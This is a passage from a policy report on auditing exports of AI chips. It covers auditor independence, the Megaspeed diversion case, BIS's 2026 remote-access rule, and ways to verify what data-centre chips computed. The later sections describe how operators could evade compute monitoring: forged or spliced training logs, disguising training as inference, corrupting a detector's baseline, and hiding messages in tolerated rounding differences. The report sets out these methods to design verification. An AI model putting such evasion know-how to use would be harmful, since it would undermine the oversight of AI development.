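The weakest part of the proposal is that the importer hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. BIS accreditation and penalties resemble the safeguards that failed there. But this is fairly easy to fix, because the rest of the proposal would still work if BIS assigned the auditors.

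### Objections to private auditors

Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That works out at roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for an overseas visit that includes technical tests. If each visit cost $15,000, the total would be $12.6 million a year, still 0.025% of the purchase price. This is trivial for a large data centre. It would be a heavier burden for a company with two $540,000 servers, because one visit would cost 1.4% of what it had paid for them.

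**Trade secrets.** Data-centre operators may not want outsiders to learn who their customers are or how they arrange their equipment. But an auditor checking that chips are present needs serial numbers, signed replies from the chips and power records, not customers' data or AI models. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to exclude chip manufacturers as auditors, though Grunewald would allow them to apply. A manufacturer could learn about a rival's customers by auditing them, or could end up auditing its own customers.

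As with BIS's own checks, the export licence could require the foreign buyer to admit the auditor, and BIS could suspend exports if the auditor was refused access. The host government might still forbid local companies to give evidence to BIS, or put pressure on the auditor's local employees. A suspension would seriously threaten a growing data centre, but not a front company that already had all the chips it wanted.

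An auditor may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Grunewald expects auditing firms to compete on efficiency, but studies cited by Short and colleagues found that auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. Large accounting firms sell tax and consulting advice to many of the companies they might audit. If importers can't choose their auditors, auditors can't win business by being lenient, and BIS can exclude any firm that sells the importer other services.

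BIS could also become the weak point, because even honest reports won't deter misuse unless it reads and acts on them. Its specialists have left end-use checks unfinished for years, and private auditors would send them more cases.

### A contract for an AI chip auditor

The following contract combines the Gujarat reforms with the findings on factory audits and lessons from the chip cases. Its numbers are a starting point for a trial.

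| Term | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Assignment | BIS chooses the auditing firm at random from accredited firms that have no other business with the importer or seller. The importer can't reject or dismiss it. |
| Pay | The importer pays a fee per chip into a fund that BIS controls. The fund pays the auditor a flat rate that covers a proper visit, plus a bonus for accuracy. |
| Rotation | No individual returns to the same site within three years. Every team includes someone with experience of testing servers. |
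| Evidence | The auditor records the serial numbers she chose, the chips' signed replies, her own photographs, and power and lease records from independent sources. She sends them to BIS that day, and BIS keeps them for ten years. |
| Repeat checks | A different team revisits a random 20% of sites without warning within two weeks, and checks every large order before the next delivery. It does not see the first report beforehand. |
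| Sanctions | A firm that files a false report repays its fees, pays a penalty and loses its accreditation, and BIS orders new audits of its other sites. Individuals who lied knowingly face prosecution. |

The accuracy bonus needs more careful design than it did in Gujarat. If only 2% of sites have missing chips, an auditor who skips every visit and reports that no chips are missing will agree with the repeat check 98% of the time. BIS should therefore compare details that only a visitor could know, such as the signed replies and the reading on the power meter. It shouldn't pay a bonus for each violation found, because that would reward false accusations.

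A chip smuggler can also afford much larger bribes than a textile plant. Suppose the smuggler offers an auditor $1 million, less than 5% of what the Taiwanese buyer allegedly made. If the chance of a repeat check is 20% and the second team recognises 90% of false reports, the auditor has an 18% chance of being caught. If the authorities also confiscate the bribe, the penalty would have to exceed about $4.6 million to deter a risk-neutral auditor, by the same calculation as for smugglers. Few individuals could pay that, so the auditing firm should be liable too, which would give it a reason to supervise its staff.

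Checking every large order twice would reduce the penalty needed to outweigh the same bribe much further, to about $111,000 at a 90% chance of exposure. The smuggler could try to bribe the second team too, but he would not know who they were until they arrived. Even at $15,000, the second visit would cost about 0.02% of the price of the 130 servers in the Taiwanese order.

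## Tracing who owns the chips and who rents them

An auditor could test every chip in a data centre, find them all genuine and in place, and still miss a violation. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a customer in a restricted country logs in to a chip that never moves. Serial numbers and timed replies do not show who rents a chip or who ultimately owns it, so the auditor has to trace both through company registers, payments and contracts, and check whether the quantities in those records agree.

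Megaspeed is the best-documented example. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to an offshore unit that the Chinese gaming firm 7Road created in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed then imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, mostly for data centres in Malaysia. US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

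### The buyer, the parent and the money

An ownership audit starts with the legal buyer, the company named on the invoice. The buyer's address is weak evidence of where the chips are. IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* reports that Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. An audit should also check whether the buyer appears capable of using what it buys. A 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, relaying a New York Times investigation, described Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore as nearly empty.

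A company may buy chips from a seller other than the chip maker. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought most of its first $2 billion of Nvidia products from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions, according to a copy of the Times investigation in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Nvidia might not have listed Megaspeed as a direct customer for those sales, which is presumably why investigators asked Nvidia for records of indirect sales as well as direct ones.

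Next, the auditor traces ownership from the buyer to its parent, then to the parent's owners, and finally to named people. US rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an auditor who stops one company too early can reach the wrong conclusion. C4ADS (2026) describes a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. The auditor also needs to check earlier entries in the register. Megaspeed changed hands four days before it became an official Nvidia partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. On the day of the approval, the current entry would have shown only the new owner.

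A company can be independent on paper and still rely on one customer for its money. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, a tiny fraction of what it later spent, so an auditor would have asked who was paying. Part of the answer is in internal records seen by Reuters. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems in a deal with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

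That deposit was about $3.4 million per system. In November 2025 Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for $787 million, or roughly $3.2 million per rack of 72. If the 615 systems were racks like these, the deposit would have covered their full price. That wouldn't make Apex the legal owner, and the records don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. But an auditor would want to know who gets the machines if Megaspeed can't repay the deposit.

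Contracts should show who owns the chips and who rents them. A five-year lease that lets the customer buy the servers for a dollar at the end is effectively a sale. If a lease allows subletting, the auditor also has to identify anyone the customer sublets to. Contracts between companies in the same group can hide the real customer. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million of cloud services between its own Singaporean and Malaysian companies, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeedの133億ドル契約、米中AI規制の抜け道と規制当局の対応*. An auditor who stopped at that contract would learn only that one part of Megaspeed was renting from another.

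### Reconciling the counts

The auditor then compares the number of chips that sellers shipped, the number that customs recorded and the number that the operator can produce. For any period,

chips delivered = chips installed + chips in storage + chips resold or scrapped + chips unaccounted for

Sellers and customs officers supply the figure on the left. The operator supplies most of the figures on the right, and the auditor checks them by visiting sites, asking landlords and obtaining the resale contracts. The gap is what remains after subtracting these figures from the one on the left.

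The best-known gap in the chip trade is the 50,000 units reportedly missing from Nvidia's account of Megaspeed. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a later Bloomberg report reprinted by Hindustan Times, explains how Bloomberg calculated that figure. In 2025 Nvidia visited 12 data centres, owned by eight companies in three countries, and sent BIS an inventory of what it found. In mid-November Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared the inventory with trade records and found that Nvidia had counted 50,000 fewer units than its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed.

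The 50,000 figure is the difference between two sets of records. Nobody has seen 50,000 chips in China, and BIS has not published a count. Epoch AI lists the missing chips among the evidence of diversion by cloud companies, but it cites Bloomberg, so its listing is not independent confirmation. The gap is large, though. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips in Megaspeed's customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, and 50,000 is more than a third of that.

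After Bloomberg asked about the difference, Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware. It declined to say how many chips it had found. Stored chips can legitimately be part of the count, and a company may have many of them while it waits for a building or a power connection. But 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, which earn nothing in storage. Somebody would also need to test a sample, because stored servers could be replicas like those in the Supermicro case. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

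Gaps between records can also have innocent causes. If one record counts servers and another counts chips, the second total will be eight times the first. Customs records running to the end of November 2025 would include the 17,544 chips that arrived that month, while a count made in October would not. The auditor must also decide which companies to include. Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports The Information's estimate that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips. That estimate may be higher than Bloomberg's 136,000 partly because it covers more companies or a longer period.

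Money is even easier to count twice. The Reuters records list 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion, but this total includes overlapping commitments and deals that may never have gone through. TradingCenter.it's *Nvidia e Megaspeed, Reuters ricostruisce accordi per 13,3 miliardi* gives the hypothetical example of a customer who signs a $100 million contract and pays $30 million of it in advance. Adding both entries gives $130 million for a $100 million contract. Financial records are better for showing who deals with whom than for estimating how many chips they have.

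Matching serial numbers is more reliable than comparing totals, because an operator that had sold 1,000 new chips and bought 1,000 old ones would still have the right total. Serial numbers can also connect records created for purposes other than export enforcement. In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company had pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a bank loan. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker.

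Gigabyte then confirmed that the number matched equipment it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It said it had permission for the shipment and the customer had agreed not to resell the equipment, but it could not track the rack after delivery. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack. The case shows that a promise not to resell gives little assurance if nobody inspects the goods after delivery.

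### What the checks on Megaspeed left unsettled

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. That September, one of its officials visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. American officials worried that someone would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

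According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised by MeriTalk, investigators then requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean authorities made an on-site check and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

The listing did not stop deliveries. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia says its voluntary block remains in place but has not explained the shipments to the Times, which found them. It has argued that the Commerce Department allowed it to supply Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. A seller's block is ineffective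 if distributors can still deliver the goods, or if it names the parent company but a subsidiary places the order.

The government was also slow. The Justice Department took over the investigation and asked BIS to pause its own work in late 2025. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* points out that BIS could have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology without waiting for a criminal case. BIS did not add Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the on-site check. Suppliers now need a licence to send either company anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

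Megaspeed says that inspections by the US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. Even if that is true, inspectors can't establish from a visit who financed the chips, who rented them or whether they stayed in the building afterwards. Megaspeed also says that Singapore closed its investigation earlier in 2026 without taking action against the company. Singapore was investigating possible breaches of its own laws, so its decision doesn't settle whether anyone broke US law.

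Malaysia is still investigating whether Speedmatrix sent any of its imported hardware abroad. Its prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country. The investigation is limited because Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips only on 14 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. A shipment to China in 2024 could have broken US rules without breaking Malaysia's permit rule. The permit rule makes companies disclose when chips leave Malaysia, but not who rents the chips that stay. The trade ministry has said it could introduce further restrictions.

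On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips and assess its compliance. It did not disclose how many chips it owns or which models they are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed chose the firm itself, which raises the usual doubts about auditor independence. An inventory taken now would also not show who used the chips in 2025. The inventory would be much more useful if the firm checked every serial number against the suppliers' lists and published how many it could not match.

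In a separate case, Singapore prosecutors have brought 41 charges against a man who was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, according to Tom's Hardware. The two companies bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips. Prosecutors allege the two companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia, which faces charges of making false claims to obtain servers. Five people and six companies are now defendants. The charges concern fraud and criminal proceeds, and the investigation has not found that the servers reached China. An auditor who stopped at Aperia would not have found the companies that bought the servers.

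### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, tracing a data centre's customers often revealed no violation, because renting chips to a Chinese company seemed to be legal. BIS changed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

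Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips that restricted companies can access. According to National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight, exceed the limit of 12 million, since each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Four racks of the newer GB300 chips are enough to reach it. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case, with 592 B300 chips at 54,000 TPP each, would total more than twice the limit.

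BIS also says that an older provision has covered some rentals since 2023. Under its reading, a licence is necessary if a restricted company has more than half of a data centre's total computing power. The two tests cover different rentals. A data centre that rents 800 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company provides more than 12 million TPP, although the tenant has only 8% of the chips. One that rents 300 of its 500 H100s to the same company provides less than 5 million TPP, but the older test applies because the tenant has 60% of the chips. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) suggests that the older test may make it difficult to rent whole servers to Chinese customers.

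The rule makes suppliers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. To show it didn't know of a forbidden use, a supplier must get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any tenant. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This helps an auditor considerably, because a data centre can no longer protect its supplier by staying silent.

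If an operator lets restricted companies use more than the limit after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply AI models for restricted companies. An independent firm with no Chinese owner could therefore be, in effect, a restricted tenant because of its clients.

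A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the chip model and the quantity. The 12 million limit still applies to American-owned data centres abroad. The monthly reports could be a good second set of figures to reconcile against, but they cover only the buyers that BIS considers least risky.

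The limit doesn't apply to computing in the United States, because the rule covers only foreign data centres. It also doesn't apply to computing for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement and the system can't generate new content.

Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article, but companies must comply in the meantime.

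### Adding up tenants by their owner

The limit works only if the auditor adds up the right tenants. Suppose two linked data centres have 2,000 H100s between them and rent them to four customers, as in this invented example:

| Tenant on the contract | Ultimate parent | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company in Singapore | Company X, China | 300 | 4.7 million |
| Research firm in Malaysia | Company X, China | 250 | 4.0 million |
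| Cloud reseller in Thailand | Company X, China | 250 | 4.0 million |
| Bank in Thailand | The bank itself | 1,200 | 19.0 million |

An operator that compared each contract with the limit would flag only the bank, which is the one tenant that doesn't count. The other three, when grouped by ultimate parent, have 800 chips and 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. The older test would not cover them because they have only 40% of the total computing power.

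If the auditor fails to trace even one of the three to Company X, the total falls to 8.7 million or less and the data centres appear to be within the limit. If she has a 70% chance of tracing each one, independently of the others, she has a 34% chance of tracing all three. Splitting capacity among more subsidiaries lowers that chance further. If she finds a total of 8 million and one tenant is still unexplained, she should therefore treat the audit as incomplete.

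Having a different Chinese company own the reseller would not help the operator. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that all restricted companies receive, so unrelated Chinese tenants count together. The auditor still has to find each tenant's ultimate owner to know whether to include that tenant's access.

The total also depends on which buildings count as linked. The rule covers separate data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the links are only digital. If the buildings were not linked, a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, for a total of 7,000 chips. Each operator would be providing only 11.1 million TPP, and none would know about the other nine. Only someone with every operator's records could add them up. BIS could get those records, but suppliers are only expected to have the information ready to provide,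 so BIS would have to ask for it and match the owners' names itself.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may not have the legal power to impose all of this. Export law covers sending goods, software or technology to somebody, and BIS had said in its own guidance that a cloud provider sends the user none of these. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud access. The bill did not become law. A company challenging the rule could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if, as it now says, it already has that authority.

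BIS's position seems strongest when a supplier is about to ship a chip, because the shipment is a physical export and the government has long set conditions on exports based on how the buyer will use the goods. Its position looks weaker when the chips are already installed and an operator accepts a new tenant. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by continuing to serve its Chinese customers without a licence.

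BIS now says that its 2023 rule covered renting out computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. This claim is also likely to be contentious, because the rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China without stating that this included rentals. An auditor who finds a 2024 lease giving a Chinese company 60% of a data centre can establish the facts, but a court may have to decide whether they amount to a violation.

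### What customer checks miss

A know-your-customer check depends heavily on what the customer chooses to reveal. A restricted company can ask a friend or employee to hold its shares, and the share register will then list the wrong owner. Asking for a passport and a company certificate will not expose this, because both may be genuine.

Control without ownership is even harder to detect. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by restricted parties, but BIS suspended it that November for a year (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). A restricted company that owned 49% of a cloud provider and had lent the other shareholder the money for the remaining 51% would fall below that threshold but might control every important decision. The remote-access rule is better because it covers control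 as well as ownership, but the evidence of control is in loan agreements and private instructions that no public register contains.

Operators that want such evidence may be unable to get it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give data centres the information they need about their customers' customers. A tenant could refuse to answer without breaking its contract. New leases could require each tenant to name its ultimate owners and any subtenants, report changes within days and let an auditor see the payments. The operator could then suspend access if the tenant refused.

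Payments are the best place to start when the ownership register shows nothing suspicious, since a restricted company that hides its ownership still has to pay for the computing power. Suppose a Singaporean start-up with $5 million in the bank rents $200 million of computing a year. Even if its owners are who they claim to be, somebody else is providing the money, and an auditor can follow the transfers back to that person. Tracing payments takes longer than checking a name against a list and may require help from banks in several countries. A data centre could reserve it for tenants whose rent far exceeds their apparent resources and for groups of tenants that pay from the same account.

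## Auditing what the chips were used for

An auditor can confirm that a data centre's chips are genuine and trace every tenant to its owner, yet still not know what the chips computed. To find out, she has to compare the operator's account of the work with evidence that the operator can't easily forge. Ideally, she would do this without learning customers' data or a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

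*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design that later ones build on. It assumes a "covert adversary", who will cheat only if he can still appear to comply. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the operator would keep records that explained every snapshot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues add power sensors, network monitoring and a running total of the chips' computation.

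### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting starts with the total computation a site performed over a period and subtracts the declared work that the auditor has verified:

unexplained computation = total computation − verified declared work

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they average 40% of that speed for 30 days, they complete about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the auditor verifies 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the remaining 0.34 × 10²⁵, about a third of the total, is unexplained.

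The result depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure, which the auditor has to estimate. An error of ten percentage points changes the total by 0.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true figure were 30%, only 0.08 × 10²⁵ would be unexplained, and if it were 50%, 0.60 × 10²⁵ would be. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An operator hiding a workload would claim low utilisation to reduce the unexplained amount.

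They suggest not using the operator's figure. The auditor would count the hours for which the chips were active, then calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken if the operator had run it efficiently. Any hours beyond that would be unexplained. This prevents an operator from blaming hidden work on inefficiency, but it can make an honest, inefficient operator look guilty. If the operator in the example declared all 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the auditor assumed 50% utilisation, the declared work would explain only 80% of the hours. To limit such false alarms, the auditor could base her assumption on what similar sites achieve and give honest operators technical help to match it.

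The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, but the energy needed for each operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the chip's clock speed, its temperature and how much data it moves. The same reading might therefore fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

Repeated operations create another discrepancy. In each training step, a chip runs the model forwards to get an answer, then works backwards to find how to adjust the weights. Chips often discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass, because storing and fetching them would take a lot of memory and time. The operator's declaration is worked out from the size of the model and its training data, so it counts these repeated operations only once.

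The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total by a third. In the example, 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared training would then require about 0.93 × 10²⁵ on the chips, and the repetition would legitimately account for 0.23 × 10²⁵ of the remainder. But an operator could also falsely claim this repetition and use the 0.23 × 10²⁵ for hidden work. Baker and colleagues would cap the allowance for repetition. The strictest cap, zero, would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so it is easier to account for.

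The remainder only has to be too small for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, one month's remainder of 0.34 × 10²⁵ would be too small, but three such months would total 1.02 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit. The auditor therefore has to carry each month's remainder forward and add up the remainders from sites that could have worked together.

Several methods could verify the declared work or limit what the operator could do with the remainder:

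| Method | What the auditor needs | What she learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running logged work | Logs, saved weights and a cluster that both sides trust | Whether the declared work produces the declared result | Limited experiments on training; exact repeats of inference across several Nvidia chips |
| Weight snapshots | Secure low-level software on the chips | Whether a chip worked on an undeclared model | Proposal |
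| Power signals | A sensor on each chip or server | Whether the chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Tests on individual chips and simulations of data centres |
| Traffic recording | Devices on the network links, and the keys to any encryption | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | Proposal with an unsolved analysis problem |
| Traffic limits | Network equipment, cameras and inspections | Whether groups of chips can train together | Proposal that mostly uses existing equipment |

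### Re-running part of the logged work

The most direct way to verify a declared training run is to repeat some of it:

1. During the run, the operator logs the code, the data and the order in which the model saw the data. It also saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
2. The operator gives the auditor a hash of each item. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the item but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
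3. The auditor chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. A cluster that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the later one and compares the results.
5. The cluster tells the auditor only whether they match.

If the log divides a run into 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false, re-running 60 random segments gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. For the 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example, that would take about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 24 days on a trusted cluster of 500 similar chips. This is practical for a site with 10,000 chips, but somebody has to build and guard the cluster.

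An operator could also join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the segment containing the join would be false, so 60 checks would have a 6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment with methods that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

Some other forgeries would pass a simple re-run. An operator could write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the supposed data, and the trusted cluster would reproduce the declared result exactly. To make this harder, the auditor can require the run to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order. She can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw most recently, as real models tend to do. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments, and a new attack might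 get past them.

The operator may also exaggerate how much computation its declared work used, by submitting the same run twice or padding the code with useless calculations that the chips never did. Either would raise the verified figure and make the remainder too small. An auditor can search for duplicates fairly easily, but padding is harder to find because she must decide which calculations serve a purpose.

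Re-running shows that the declared work is genuine but not that the chips did nothing else. To address this with Shavit's snapshots, an inspector would select chips at random and ask the operator to match each saved snapshot to a logged run. If a forbidden run had used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, a sample of about 30 would have a 95% chance of including one, by the sampling formula used earlier. Detection would also require that the selected chip had saved a snapshot during the run and protected it from alteration. Many chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit accepts that a violator could use such chips for a run too small for his system to detect.

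### Why two correct runs can give different answers

One technical problem with re-running is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

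AI chips keep more digits but do vast numbers of additions, often in an order that depends on how many customers are using the system. *DiFR* (2025) explains that software can fix the order, so that the same model on the same kind of chip gives identical results. The auditor can then demand an exact match, but many companies run customised software on several kinds of chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialised units inside Nvidia's chips also follow unspecified rules for rounding and the order of addition, so an auditor who repeats correct work on an ordinary processor may get a different answer.

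If the auditor responds by accepting approximate matches, she gives a dishonest operator room to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an operator could hide messages in the small differences she tolerates, modify its software or process extra, unreported requests. Cankaya found that widely used inference software can give exactly repeatable results without settings that slow it down, provided the operator records the right information and the software avoids a class of operations whose order varies. The auditor doesn't need identical chips, because Cankaya's program reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chip models.

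This is a strong reply to the objection that inference is too unpredictable to check. For training, auditors may still have to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues cite some experiments in which random variation between training runs was small compared with the signs of cheating, but they don't claim this would hold for the largest runs.

### Recognising work from its power use

Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. During training, the chip updates the model's weights after each backward pass. This step uses less power than the calculations around it and has no equivalent in inference. An auditor could therefore classify a chip's work as training or inference from a sensor on its power supply, without seeing any code.

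In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's power use can reveal what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

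Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception was diluted LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and spreads the updates among ordinary inference. The software detected it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule to catch this disguise, its success is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet.

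*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity instead of a separate sensor. Accuracy was about 98% across nine kinds of chip, but only 43% on the hardest disguise tested, a form of diluted LoRA fine-tuning. Built-in readings are easy to collect, but an operator that controls the software could replay readings from permitted work while the chip did something else.

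Scher and Thiergart had expected many such classifiers to be easy to fool, perhaps by making training 20% slower. The experiments are more encouraging, since most disguises slowed training by more than 20% and still failed. However, a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept training at a third of the normal speed, and could pay to develop better disguises.

#### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

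A classifier has to recognise every form of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the auditor could instead record the power pattern of permitted work while checking the code, then look for anything that departs from it. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using an H200 running a very small model (168 million weights). Kimpson trained the detection software only on recordings of an idle chip and ordinary inference.

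The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it monitored a chip continuously for 8.8 hours and caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm. The only disguise in that test was switching between training and inference, and none of the five disguises was designed to beat this detector. Kimpson also didn't try diluted LoRA, which had caused the most trouble in the earlier experiments.

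At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate might be higher at a busy site, because the tested chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. An auditor could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of connected chips raised alarms for hours, as they should during a large training run. This approach might miss a run that the operator had spread thinly, but so might most other methods.

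The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is making them, the software will treat training as normal. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of permitted work to set how unusual a pattern must be to trigger an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of ordinary training to those recordings hid one form of disguised training completely. The system raised no extra false alarms, so it would have appeared to be working well.

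An honest mistake can do similar damage. In another test, Kimpson taught the software using only one part of inference but included idle time when setting the threshold, and the software missed all 188 episodes. An auditor should watch as the recordings are made, spread them over several days and occasionally run known training to check whether the software detects it. Some of that training should be disguised, because the corrupted system in the 90-second test still recognised ordinary training.

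An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The work could be a scientific simulation or a test that somebody forgot to list. Classifiers designed to detect training can also be wrong. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated five loads that were not training, including regular bursts of customer requests, and all five looked like training. A false match could start an expensive investigation, so the auditor needs a second source of evidence, and re-running the declared work is a good one. The paper cites related work in which power measurements set a much tighter limit on possible hidden computation once the auditor could re-run the declared work.

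### Recording or restricting traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so their network traffic is another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of it with devices that both sides have inspected. The auditor would feed the sample into trusted computers, which would re-run individual pieces of work and check whether the traffic is consistent with the declared code.

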